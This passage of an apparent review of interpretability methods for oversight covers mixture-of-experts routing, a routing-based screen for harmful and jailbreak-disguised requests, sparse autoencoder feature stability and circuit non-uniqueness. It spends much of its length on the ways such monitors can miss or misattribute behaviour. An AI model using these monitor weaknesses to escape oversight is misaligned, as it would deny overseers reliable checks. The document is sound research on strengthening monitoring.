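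The other verdicts depended on the measure the team used. The Spanish family looked selective on one set of passages, but on Wikipedia articles, removing it also hurt performance in Arabic. The mathematics family looked selective when the team measured how probable the model found correct solutions. When they scored the model's own answers, removing the family lowered accuracy by 16 points in mathematics and 11 points in general knowledge and reasoning. Removing the code family did not change the share of programming problems solved, but it greatly increased the loss on the text of the problems. These accuracy tests were small, and the drop in mathematics amounts to four of 25 problems, so it is weak evidence on its own.

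Command A+ normally runs in a compressed 4-bit form, which might have made real modules harder to detect, so the team repeated the test on the uncompressed model. Arabic was again the only family to pass the stricter rule, with a rise of 1.81. This time, Spanish narrowly failed on the raw figures as well.

### What the Command A+ controls cover

Because a test that mostly finds no modules could be insensitive, Salomone and colleagues ran their method on Qwen3-30B-A3B as a positive control. Earlier researchers had reported that this model has separate experts for languages and tasks. Salomone and colleagues measured the overlap between two lists of experts as the number on both lists divided by the number on either. Pairs of languages had an overlap of 0.60, compared with 0.19 for a language and a task. In Command A+, the corresponding overlaps were 0.49 and 0.40.

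This is some evidence that the method can find structure, but the reported figures compare lists of highly used experts, so they check the routing analysis rather than the removal test that the verdicts depend on. The comparisons for the two models also involved different kinds of subject. The team had no negative control, meaning a model known to have no modules, so it's hard to say how often the test would report a module that isn't there, which matters when one family in six passes.

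The study also seems to define a family as a list of 16 expert numbers that applies in every layer. It masks each family in every layer, and it identifies the two experts that the Spanish and Arabic families share as 30 and 86 without giving a layer. This is a problem because expert numbers are arbitrary within each layer, so renumbering the experts in a single layer would produce different families. If this reading is right, the families mix relevant and irrelevant experts, and the study may have missed modules whose members have different numbers in different layers.

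This objection doesn't undermine the Arabic result, because removing that family had a large and selective effect. But removing a different group might have a similar effect. There are about $10^{20}$ ways to choose 16 experts from 128, and the comparison used about ten of them. An auditor can say that these experts matter to Arabic far more than a typical 16 do. To say that Arabic depends on them alone, the auditor would need to search for other groups whose removal does as much damage.

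High usage was again a poor guide to importance. When Salomone and colleagues removed up to 32 of the experts used most in all the subjects, accuracy on general questions fell gradually, by only about 11 points in total.

### Routing as a warning signal

Some oversight claims require only that routing predicts something. *ROUTESCAN* (Lv, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that regulators could screen a company's traffic for harmful requests without reading the requests. When a graphics processor runs an expert, it starts threads in proportion to the number of tokens the expert receives. The company would report the thread counts for each request, and a simple linear classifier would turn them into a risk score.

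The team trained the classifier on labelled harmful prompts and harmless versions of the same prompts, then tested it on a collection left out of training. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one. AUROC ranged from 0.92 to nearly 1 across four models, two types of processor and four collections. The score also worked on prompts disguised by jailbreak methods absent from training.

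The classifier predicts well, which is not very surprising given how much text one can recover from a routing log. Lv and colleagues made the harmless prompts by replacing the harmful words, so the classifier may largely be detecting those words through the router's response to them. They removed no experts, and their classifier would work equally well on the shared-path model, in which the experts do nothing. A large coefficient on expert 17 is therefore no reason to expect the model to be safer with that expert switched off.

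The counts are also recorded while the model reads the prompt, before it writes anything, so the score can flag a harmful request but can't show whether the model complied. A regulator would also need to account for base rates. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and the classifier is right 90% of the time on both harmful and harmless requests, fewer than one flag in 100 will be correct.

Adding up the counts over a whole request gives users some privacy. When the team tried to reconstruct medical prompts from the totals, they recovered no names, dates or other exact details, although the totals still gave some indication of whether a prompt was about cancer. Nuriyev and Kulp recovered far more because they had the selections for each token, in order.

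Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Trace*, use routing to follow a model's reasoning. They built 64 measurements from the model's activations, with names such as "caution" and "arithmetic", then trained a linear model to estimate them from how heavily the network used each expert. On questions held out from training, the median correlation between the estimates and the measurements was 0.69 to 0.86, depending on the model and its settings. It fell to about zero when they shuffled the routing records.

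The routing records contain information about the particular attempt, not just the question. After Chen and colleagues removed what the words and length of each attempt could explain, routing still accounted for about 8% of the remaining variation in the measurements. The figure fell below 2% when they swapped routing records between attempts at the same question. If routing had only identified the question, the swap would have made little difference. When the team used the routing-based estimates to abandon unpromising attempts and start again, accuracy was 0.9 to 3.2 points higher than with scores swapped between attempts.

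The model's failed attempts often got stuck dividing a problem into more and more cases. The team also edited the router to raise the scores of experts that seemed to promote this behavior, and accuracy fell from 38% to zero. An equally strong edit to unrelated experts reduced accuracy just as much, so the drop alone is not strong evidence about the targeted experts. The two edits differed only in how the model failed. With the targeted edit, it wrote heading after heading of the form "Case 12", up to 100 in one attempt, which happened in none of the 160 attempts with the unrelated edit.

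In a second experiment, the team suppressed a group of experts that were overused in incorrect attempts. The model's answers became 46 tokens shorter on average, whereas an equally strong edit to other experts made them 48 tokens longer. Both experiments were small, but they support a claim about what the experts do, which correlations could not. The team chose which experts to edit based on the directions in which they push the activations or on their use in incorrect attempts, not on the largest coefficients of the model that predicts the 64 measurements. The success of the edits therefore does not show that those coefficients identify the experts responsible.

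## Features found by sparse autoencoders

A network's designers set the boundaries of its experts, but an analyst has to train a sparse autoencoder to find its features. That training has its own seed and settings, so a feature the analyst labelled "medical advice" may be missing from the next autoencoder, even though the audited model has not changed.

### Comparing two dictionaries

An SAE turns an activation vector $h$ into a list $z$ of $m$ non-negative coefficients, then tries to rebuild $h$ from them:

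$$z = \sigma(Wh + b), \qquad \hat h = Dz + b'.$$

The columns $d_1,\dots,d_m$ of the dictionary $D$ are the SAE features, and the function $\sigma$ sets most coefficients to zero. A ReLU SAE zeroes the negative coefficients and is trained to minimise $\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \alpha\sum_i z_i$, where the second term penalises positive coefficients. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest coefficients and zeroes the rest, so it needs no penalty.

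Analysts normally give every column length 1, which removes the freedom to rescale. The order of the columns remains arbitrary, so analysts compare two dictionaries by the directions of their columns. They usually count two columns as a match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. Chance would almost never produce such a match. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2's smallest version, the best of 16,384 random directions would rarely have a cosine above 0.2 with a given feature. But the threshold is still lenient, because two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are 46 degrees apart.

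It makes little difference whether an analyst matches each feature with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary or looks for the best one-to-one pairing, which is the same assignment problem as aligning experts across training runs.

### New seeds on the same data

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if comparing the columns of $D$ and comparing the rows of $W$ both matched it to the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this measure, 30% of features were shared between SAEs with 131,072 entries on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, and 42% between SAEs with 32,768 entries on Pythia 160M, a much smaller model. Training more SAEs only slowly increased the share of features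 with a counterpart, and with nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them still had none in the other eight.

Features without a counterpart had lower interpretability scores on average, but some were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated names of places and institutions, mostly in legal citations, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.85 out of 1. The feature paired with it in the second run responded to punctuation. Someone who had trained only the second SAE might never have learned that the model tracks legal citations.

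Comparing two runs gives only a yes or a no for each feature. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated a probability instead. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries, of which 64 were active at a time. For each feature $d_i$ in one run, they computed the share of the other 95 runs that contained a match:

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{r=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(d_i, d_j^{(r)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big\}.$$

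The mean reappearance probability was about 0.75. About 52% of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.

The mean is also the expected share of features that a single new run would find again, so it can be compared with the 30% and 42% above. Several differences in method could explain the gap. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the columns of $D$, used smaller dictionaries and worked on the residual stream (the running total that each layer adds to) rather than on a feedforward layer. The matching algorithm is an unlikely cause, since both teams got almost the same result with nearest neighbours as with one-to-one pairing.

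An auditor who cares about one feature can check its stability with five new runs instead of 96. A feature with a reappearance probability of one half would appear in all five only 3% of the time, so finding it in all five is decent evidence that it is fairly stable.

### How much the unstable features matter

Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To allow for this, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the unstable features still barely reduced the share of variance the SAE explained, while removing the stable ones reduced it substantially. The effect on GPT-2's next-token predictions was similar.

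Stable and unstable features also respond to different things. Automatic descriptions mentioned a "substring", as in words that start with "Tor", for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones. Descriptions of stable features more often mentioned phrases, or groups of words with related meanings such as expressions of uncertainty.

This is reassuring about the typical unstable feature, but less reassuring for oversight, because the removal experiments average over ordinary text. A feature active once in 100,000 tokens, on one kind of dangerous request, would hardly affect either measure.

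Longer training reduced the unstable share, which leveled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens, so unfinished training doesn't fully explain the instability. The type of SAE had a larger effect, as these results from the same layer of GPT-2 show.

| SAE type | Average active entries | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
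| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 88% | 72% | 3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |

Hierarchical TopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of $k$, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature. The ReLU version is far more reproducible than TopK but reconstructs less of the activations. It may be stable because its penalty narrows the set of acceptable solutions, but that narrower set may not contain the right one.

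The team also pooled the features of many runs and built new SAEs from those that recurred most often. After brief further training, these SAEs explained about as much variance as ordinary ones. Some of their features drifted back towards lower reappearance probabilities during this training, which suggests that the less stable directions contribute to reconstruction.

### A plane without axes

When a feature does not reappear in a new SAE, the new SAE may not capture that part of the activations at all, or it may represent it with different directions. The second case resembles the rotated Gaussian factors, and a two-dimensional example can show it.

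Suppose part of the activations lies in a plane, with points spread evenly in every direction. Dictionary A has entries at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and dictionary B has entries at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Every point in the plane lies between two neighbouring entries of A, so it is a sum of non-negative amounts of those two. The same holds for B. Take the point $(0,1)$:

$$\text{A:}\quad 0.58\,(1,\,0) + 1.15\,(-0.5,\,0.87), \qquad \text{B:}\quad 1.15\,(0.5,\,0.87) + 0.58\,(-1,\,0).$$

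Both descriptions are exact up to rounding and use two entries, with coefficients that add up to the same total. The totals are also equal when averaged over all directions, so neither a limit on active entries nor a penalty on coefficient size gives a reason to choose one dictionary over the other. Yet the closest entries of A and B are 60 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.5, so none of the three features reappears in the other dictionary at a threshold of 0.7.

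The plane is the same in both dictionaries, so deleting all three entries of either one removes the same part of every activation. But deleting only A's entry at 0 degrees moves the point to $(-0.58, 1)$, which no single deletion from B does. A claim about the plane can therefore remain true after the SAE is retrained even if a claim about a single entry does not.

Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in a simulation with 100 true features in 32 dimensions. Twenty of the features lay in the same plane, and each artificial activation was the sum of eight features. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 features outside the plane almost every time, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

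The evidence that GPT-2's unstable features arise in this way is suggestive. Unstable directions from one run lie close to the subspace spanned by unstable directions from another. They occupy about 60% to 65% of the total effective dimensions, compared with 80% for stable ones. That is still around 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, far more than the two of a plane. Some of the overlap would also be expected by chance, since a random direction would have roughly 60% of its squared length inside a subspace that large. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one run provides stronger evidence. It did nearly as well on other runs, so unstable features come from a recognisable region. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature is a case of ambiguous axes.

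### Good labels from untrained networks

A convincing label may not be independent evidence that a feature is real. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. Such a model has learned nothing.

A language model wrote descriptions of 100 features sampled from each SAE, basing each description on passages that activated the feature. It then saw passages with certain tokens marked and used the description to judge whether the marks were in the right places. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where each occurrence of a token received new random numbers as input, so a repeated word had a different input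 each time. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones.

The likely explanation is that text has a sparse structure before any network processes it. The word "insulin" is rare, and even a random network gives it a fairly consistent activation, so an SAE can learn a feature for it, and the label "mentions of insulin" will be accurate. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks tended to respond to one token or a few, while features from trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers.

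A high score therefore supports the claim that a feature is active on the text its label describes, but not that training created the feature or that the model uses it. Reappearance across seeds was a better test of whether training created the features. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of features that reappeared collapsed, although the descriptions could still score well. That comparison covers one architecture, but it is an easy check to add.

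### Changing the size of the dictionary

Even with a fixed seed, someone has to choose the dictionary size $m$. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether some size yields a canonical set of features: unique, complete and made up of features that cannot be broken down further.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds a complete set of features. It used SAEs of eight sizes, from 768 to 98,304 features, all trained on one layer of GPT-2, and inserted single features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the feature carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it got worse, the feature duplicated information the smaller SAE already represented, and had to replace the smaller SAE's version rather than be added alongside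 it. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smallest SAE's reconstruction was noticeably worse on passages where that feature was active.

To test whether features divide further, the team trained a second SAE on the dictionary of the first. The second SAE represented each of 49,152 features as a combination of about four out of 2,304 simpler ones. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given such a list of parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the dictionary, so the list leaves out much of what distinguishes the Einstein feature.

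Leask and colleagues use coloured shapes to explain how a larger dictionary can merge features that a smaller one keeps separate. With three colours and three shapes, a six-entry dictionary can have one feature for each colour and each shape, and a blue square activates two of them. A nine-entry dictionary can have one feature for each combination, so only one is active at a time. Training for sparsity then favours a "blue square" feature over separate "blue" and "square" features. An auditor who wanted to monitor everything blue would find a single feature for it in the six-entry dictionary but not in the nine-entry one.

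### When a sparse dictionary is unique

The plane and blue square examples show two ways a dictionary can fail to be unique. In the plane example, sparser data would have distinguished dictionary A from dictionary B. If every point had lain exactly on one of A's three directions, A would have needed one entry per point and B would have needed two.

In general, suppose at most $K$ dictionary entries are active at a time and two lists of coefficients, $z$ and $z'$, give the same activation. Then $D(z-z')=0$, and $z-z'$ has at most $2K$ non-zero coefficients. If every set of $2K$ columns of $D$ is linearly independent, then $z=z'$. At most two directions in a plane can be linearly independent, so the three entries in the plane meet the condition for $K=1$ but not for $K=2$.

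This makes the coefficients unique once the dictionary is known. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a stronger result about the dictionary itself. Let $f(x)$ be the network's representation of an input $x$. Their Theorem 1 assumes that:

- $f(x) = Az(x)$ exactly for every input, where $A$ has $M$ columns of length 1 and $z(x)$ has at most $K$ non-zero entries, none of them negative;
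- for some fixed $\gamma>0$, $\|Av\| \ge \gamma\|v\|$ for every $v$ with at most $2K$ non-zero entries, a quantitative form of the independence condition;
- $z$ is $K$-rich, meaning that for every set of $K$ features, the coefficient vectors that use only those features do not all fit into finitely many subspaces of dimension less than $K$.

Suppose another dictionary also reproduces $f$ exactly, has $m$ entries of which at most $k are active at a time, and meets the same condition on its own columns. The theorem shows that this dictionary is the original with its entries renumbered if $m=M$ and $k=K$, if $k<K$, or if $m<M$ and $k<2K$. Every exact dictionary that meets the condition must therefore sometimes use at least $K$ active entries, or at least $2K$ if it has fewer than $M$ entries.

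The proof for dictionaries of equal size is easiest to see with $K=2$. Richness ensures that inputs using features 1 and 2 fill out a plane, which no finite set of lines can cover, so the rival must also use two entries to span that plane. That plane alone doesn't determine its axes, but features 1 and 3 span another plane, and the two planes meet in a single line, the direction of feature 1. The rival's planes meet in the same line, so the rival must contain that direction too. Peng and colleagues prove the statement about smaller dictionaries by a counting argument that pairs each column of $A$ with a different column of the rival.

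Richness also excludes "blue square" as a dictionary entry. If blueness and squareness vary in strength independently, the activations of blue squares span a plane, which a single direction cannot reproduce. The nine-entry dictionary is exact only if blueness and squareness always occur in a fixed proportion.

The theorem's assumptions are strong. A text about jazz is also about music, so no input activates "jazz" without "music", which is enough to violate richness. The theorem also does not cover rival dictionaries with more than $M$ entries and at least $K$ active, and a developer who chooses a dictionary of 131,072 entries doesn't know whether $M$ is larger or smaller. Finally, real SAEs leave part of every activation unexplained.

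### Three predictions about larger dictionaries

Peng and colleagues call the entries of $A$ atomic features, and their second theorem concerns dictionaries that are too small to hold them all. Let $p_i$ be the probability that atom $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these probabilities over all atoms after the $m$ most common. A dictionary of size $m$ with nearly the best possible error approximately recovers every atom for which

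$$p_i \ge C\,T(m),$$

where $C$ does not depend on $m$ or $M$. This requires the right sparsity, $k=K$, and a distribution in which each atom is sometimes active without each other atom. The guarantee is modest. If the $i$-th most common atom has a probability proportional to $1/i^2$, it covers a number of atoms proportional to $\sqrt m$, though many more were recovered in the team's simulations.

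A third theorem handles pairs such as music and jazz. For any $\lambda \ge 0$,

$$z_{\text{music}}\,a_{\text{music}} + z_{\text{jazz}}\,a_{\text{jazz}} = (z_{\text{music}} + \lambda z_{\text{jazz}})\,a_{\text{music}} + z_{\text{jazz}}\,(a_{\text{jazz}} - \lambda a_{\text{music}}).$$

The direction for jazz is therefore not unique. But both versions are active on exactly the same texts, and by the theorem, large enough dictionaries recover these patterns of activity. A monitor that only checks whether "jazz" is active would work with either version, but steering the model by adding the jazz direction to its activations would give different results depending on the version used.

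The paper derives three predictions from these theorems. Many features of a small SAE should have matches in every larger one. SAEs trained on two different datasets should share the features that are common in both. Large enough SAEs should contain both broad features and their narrower children, even if the broad ones are absent at intermediate sizes.

Tests of these predictions used two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, along with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 entries and 90 million texts. The first prediction held up well. In the SAEs with 4,096 entries, 73% of the directions for one model and 69% for the other had a match in all five larger SAEs. These matches amount to about 3,000 features per model, or 2% of the largest dictionary, so the result gives little evidence about the other 98%.

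For the second prediction, SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. With principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the main directions of variation, the overlap was at most 15% and typically about 1%. Similarity between the collections therefore doesn't explain the overlap between SAEs on its own.

The third test used labelled hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species. Average recovery was best at the two largest SAE sizes for every level. For the letter "a", recovery fell and then rose as the SAEs grew, as predicted. In the SAE with 512 entries, one feature was active on at least 88% of the test words beginning with each of "ab", "ap", "as" and "ah". With 2,048 entries, the best feature for "a" was active on only 24% of the "ab" words and 34% of the "ap" words, because separate features now covered those groups. With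 131,072 entries, a single feature for "a" was again active on most of the words, with at least 93% in each group. The dip disappeared when the team allowed the smaller SAEs as many active entries as the largest ones, so the original limit may have caused much of the splitting.

### The same dictionary, different coefficients

A monitor reads the coefficients $z$, so an auditor needs to recover them as well as the dictionary. Suppose a dictionary contains "blue", "square" and "blue square", with the last pointing halfway between the other two. If two entries may be active at once, the SAE can represent a blue square as one unit each of "blue" and "square", or as 1.41 units of "blue square". Two SAEs with this dictionary could therefore disagree about whether "blue" is active.

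Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that this can happen even when the dictionary is perfectly stable. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data give nearly the same dictionary and coefficients, up to the order and signs of the entries. They prove that an SAE is nearly identifiable when reconstruction error is low, features occur in varied enough combinations, and the dictionary columns active on any two observed inputs are close to orthogonal. The last condition is easier to check than the one in Theorem 1 because it concerns only combinations that occur.

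On artificial data, Nelson and colleagues' modified SAE had nearly the same active features in two runs. The overlap (shared features divided by features active in either run) was 0.997, compared with 0.11 for an ordinary TopK SAE. On activations from Pythia 160M, the ordinary SAE had an overlap of 0.40, so about 23 of the 40 active features were the same in both runs. The full modified version had the best reconstruction but a slightly lower overlap of 0.38, while a simpler variant that allowed negative coefficients reached 0.63. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the better solutions their theory permits, but the result also means that lower reconstruction error alone does not make an SAE's readings more repeatable.

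Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs can fail to recover the true features. They study a simplified SAE that uses the same weights to encode and decode, and derive its lowest-error solution when the true features interfere in certain regular patterns. In one example, three features share two dimensions, and the second and third point in opposite directions. When the true strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the last two nearly cancel, and the SAE reports 0.5, 0.2 and 0, understating the strongest feature and missing the third. Recovery becomes exact and unique in the limit of extreme sparsity, when features are almost never active together.

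This example is consistent with Theorem 1 because opposite directions are linearly dependent, so they fail the independence condition even for $K=1$. Recovery is still possible under milder assumptions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) gives a training method that provably recovers every feature when the data follow the paper's statistical model. In all these theorems, what an SAE recovers depends on how the true features are arranged and how often they occur together. Nobody can observe either directly in a language model.

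### Whether the findings conflict

The optimistic and pessimistic papers use the same threshold of 0.7, so their main figures can stand side by side.

| What changes between runs | Activations from | Entries | Features with a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | 30% |
| Seed | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Seed | GPT-2 | 16,384 | 75% |
| Training data | Embedding models | 16,384 | 26–59% |
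| Size (a match in all five larger SAEs) | Embedding models | 4,096 | 69–73% |

The 30% that Paulo and Belrose cite as evidence of instability falls within the range that Peng and colleagues cite as evidence of stability. Paulo and Belrose were considering the hope that SAEs would list all of a model's features, which would require a figure near 100%. Peng and colleagues compared their result with principal components, where the figure is near zero. Both readings are fair. The data suggest that some features are properties of the model rather than of the SAE, but they don't support treating any one dictionary as a complete inventory.

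How common a feature is accounts for part of the rest. Peng and colleagues found that common features were more likely to persist, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features were rarer on average. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell as dictionaries grew, which doesn't contradict the theory. If the number of guaranteed features grows with $\sqrt m$, a dictionary four times as large contains twice as many of them, but they make up half as large a share of the dictionary.

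The one real disagreement is over what happens to broad features as dictionaries grow. Leask and colleagues expect larger SAEs to keep merging simple features into complicated ones, while Peng and colleagues expect the simple features to return once the SAE has enough entries and is allowed to use enough of them at a time. Both sets of existing results could be right, because the SAEs that Leask and colleagues studied kept about 35 to 44 entries active at every size, while Peng and colleagues raised the number from 32 to 128. Training large SAEs on GPT-2 with a looser limit on active entries would help settle the disagreement.

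The same experiment could help explain why some features are unstable. Larger dictionaries should stabilise them if they are rare atoms that did not fit in the smaller dictionary. If they are instead arbitrary axes in a shared subspace, more entries would not help, and auditors would do better to make claims about the subspace.

### Neurons as the units

An analyst can avoid the second training run by using neurons as the units of analysis. A feedforward layer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron's input separately, so rotating the neurons would change what the layer computes. The changes that preserve the computation are mostly renumbering and rescaling. Two analysts who open the same checkpoint get the same list of neurons without having to choose a seed or dictionary size.

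Researchers moved away from analysing neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that feedforward neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. About 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement. This does not show that each neuron has only one function, since one that affects verb agreement could do something else in other texts.

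If these findings hold across models, disagreements between SAE runs would no longer matter for claims about feedforward layers. The findings do not help with the residual stream, where many SAEs operate. Its coordinates have no special status because, apart from some details of normalisation, one can rotate them and adjust the neighbouring weights without changing the model's output.

A fixed list of neurons also does not establish which of them a behaviour depends on. In Yavuz's riddles, two groups with no neurons in common could each redirect the model's answer. Neuron labels come from the same kind of automatic description that scored well on random networks, so they need the same checks. The list would be just as reproducible for an untrained network, so agreement between analysts about the units is not evidence of what those units do.

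## Circuits that explain the same behaviour equally well

Even when analysts agree on a list of neurons or other parts, they still have to work out which ones together produce a given behaviour. The set they identify is called a circuit. An auditor might find a circuit of 40 connections for a model's refusals and conclude that monitoring those connections will detect every refusal. That conclusion does not hold if another set of connections can also produce refusals, even if the first circuit scores well on the usual tests.

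### Finding and scoring a circuit

The search starts with a graph of the whole network. Its nodes are usually attention heads and feedforward blocks, and an edge connects each node to every later node that reads its output. The graph for the smallest GPT-2 has about 32,500 edges. Researchers then choose a task and write pairs of prompts. Indirect object identification is a popular task, in which the model should complete "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The second prompt in each pair is corrupted so that it no longer determines the answer, for example by replacing the second "John" with "Anna".

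To test an edge, researchers run the clean prompt but let that edge carry the value it has on the corrupted prompt. ACDC, a widely used search algorithm, visits the edges one at a time. In the version that Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) use in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, it deletes edge $e$ from the current circuit $C$ if

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{model}} \,\|\, p_{C\setminus\{e\}}\big) < \tau,$$

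where $p_{C\setminus\{e\}}$ is the output distribution when only the remaining edges carry clean values. A higher threshold $\tau$ gives a smaller and less accurate circuit. This is slow, so other methods estimate the effect of every edge from gradients and keep the edges with the largest estimates. One of the best known, EAP-IG, moves the input gradually from corrupted to clean and averages the gradient along the way.

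Researchers score the resulting circuit in several ways:

- circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers;
- faithfulness is the share of the model's response to the clean prompt that the circuit reproduces;
- necessity is a test in which researchers corrupt the circuit, keep everything else clean and check whether the behaviour disappears;
- minimality is the number of edges in the circuit divided by the number in the whole graph.

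Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, write faithfulness as

$$\Phi = \frac{M_C(x_1) - M(x_0)}{M(x_1) - M(x_0)},$$

where $M$ measures how strongly the full model prefers the right answer, $M_C$ does the same for the circuit, $x_0$ is the corrupted prompt and $x_1$ the clean one. The ideal value is 1. (Some papers use the word for the KL divergence instead.) On a single prompt the ratio can mislead. If the model's preference rises by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.11, faithfulness is 11, although the two differ by only 0.10. If they rise by 0.80 and 0.60, faithfulness is a respectable 0.75, although the gap is twice as large. Wu and colleagues found that the most extreme scores usually came from small denominators of this kind, and not from circuits that had missed something important.

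A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on which edges are kept when it is tested. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any node that contributes at least one edge to the circuit. In Pythia-1.4b, a small open language model, this convention raised the accuracy of one set of edges from 12% to about 97%. Most of that accuracy came from edges that the search had not selected, so Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend keeping only the selected edges.

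### Two copies of the same pathway

In the earlier network, nodes $A$ and $B$ each copy the input $X$. Here the network's output is $\min(1, A+B)$, the clean input is $X=1$, and the corrupted input is $X=0$. Three reasonable searches give three different circuits.

An analyst who tests each pathway separately in the intact network finds no circuit, because disabling one has no effect while the other still works. ACDC's test of $A$ also shows no effect, but ACDC then removes $A$ before testing $B$. Corrupting $B$ now drops the output to 0, so ACDC keeps $B$. If it had tested $B$ first, it would have kept $A$ instead.

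EAP-IG finds both pathways. As the input $X$ rises from 0 to 1, the output is $\min(1, 2X)$, which increases until $X = \tfrac12$ and then stays flat. The average gradient for each pathway is therefore $\tfrac12$, so each gets half the credit.

| Circuit | Circuit error | Output after corrupting the circuit | Share of pathways kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ only | 0 | 1 (behaviour survives) | 1/2 |
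| $B$ only | 0 | 1 (behaviour survives) | 1/2 |
| $A$ and $B$ | 0 | 0 (behaviour disappears) | 1 |

Only the pair passes the necessity test, but the two single-pathway circuits tie for best on minimality. An auditor who wants to switch the behaviour off needs the pair, though either single-pathway circuit would do for a short account of how the output can be computed.

### Counting every circuit in a small network

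Real networks were not built to have exactly two copies of anything, so we have to measure how common such ties are. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues did this at small scale, using fully enumerated networks trained on logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

In the first of the two strategies tested, the analyst finds a circuit and then interprets it. The XOR network had 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and each had on average 535.8 valid interpretations, which gives about 45,500 complete explanations.

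An interpretation assigns a logical function to each neuron, and one circuit can have several interpretations. For example, a network with neurons $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $h_2 = \max(0, x_1+x_2-1)$ and output $h_1 - 2h_2$ computes XOR. If a non-zero value means "true", $h_1$ computes OR, $h_2$ computes AND, and the output is "OR but not AND". If zero means "true" for $h_1$, it computes NOR, and the output is "neither NOR nor AND". An auditor could tolerate this ambiguity, which is similar to renumbering the experts in a layer. Disagreement about which neurons belong to the circuit is more serious, because it changes which neurons the auditor would monitor or remove.

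The other strategy starts from an algorithm and looks for a place in the network that implements it. For two candidate algorithms, the team found 159 mappings onto the XOR network that were both perfect and minimal. A mapping is perfect if overwriting the network's activations always has the effect that the algorithm predicts. So this strategy did not determine where the computation happens, or even which algorithm the network runs.

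The counts grew steeply with the size of the network. They fell when the team trained one network on several functions at once, perhaps because learning more functions leaves less spare capacity for duplicates. The problem also occurred outside logic gates, in part of a network that classified handwritten digits, which had 3,209 perfect circuits.

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* looked for the conditions behind these numbers, again in small networks trained on logical functions. Wider hidden layers produced significantly more equivalent circuits. Task complexity was also a strong predictor. On simpler tasks, the networks collapsed to one causal pathway, with more and more redundant circuits.

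Many circuits can explain a behaviour perfectly even when a single pathway produces it. Suppose any combination of ten other edges can be removed without changing the behaviour. There are then $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ perfect circuits, all of which contain the same pathway. A large number of circuits is therefore not in itself evidence that a network has many mechanisms. One also has to check what the circuits have in common, and whether any two of them work without sharing the parts that matter.

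### Telling a tie from a noisy search

Language models have too many candidate circuits to enumerate. The smallest GPT-2 has 32,500 edges, which have $2^{32{,}500}$ subsets. Researchers instead repeat the search for a circuit under slightly different conditions and compare the results, but this mixes two kinds of disagreement.

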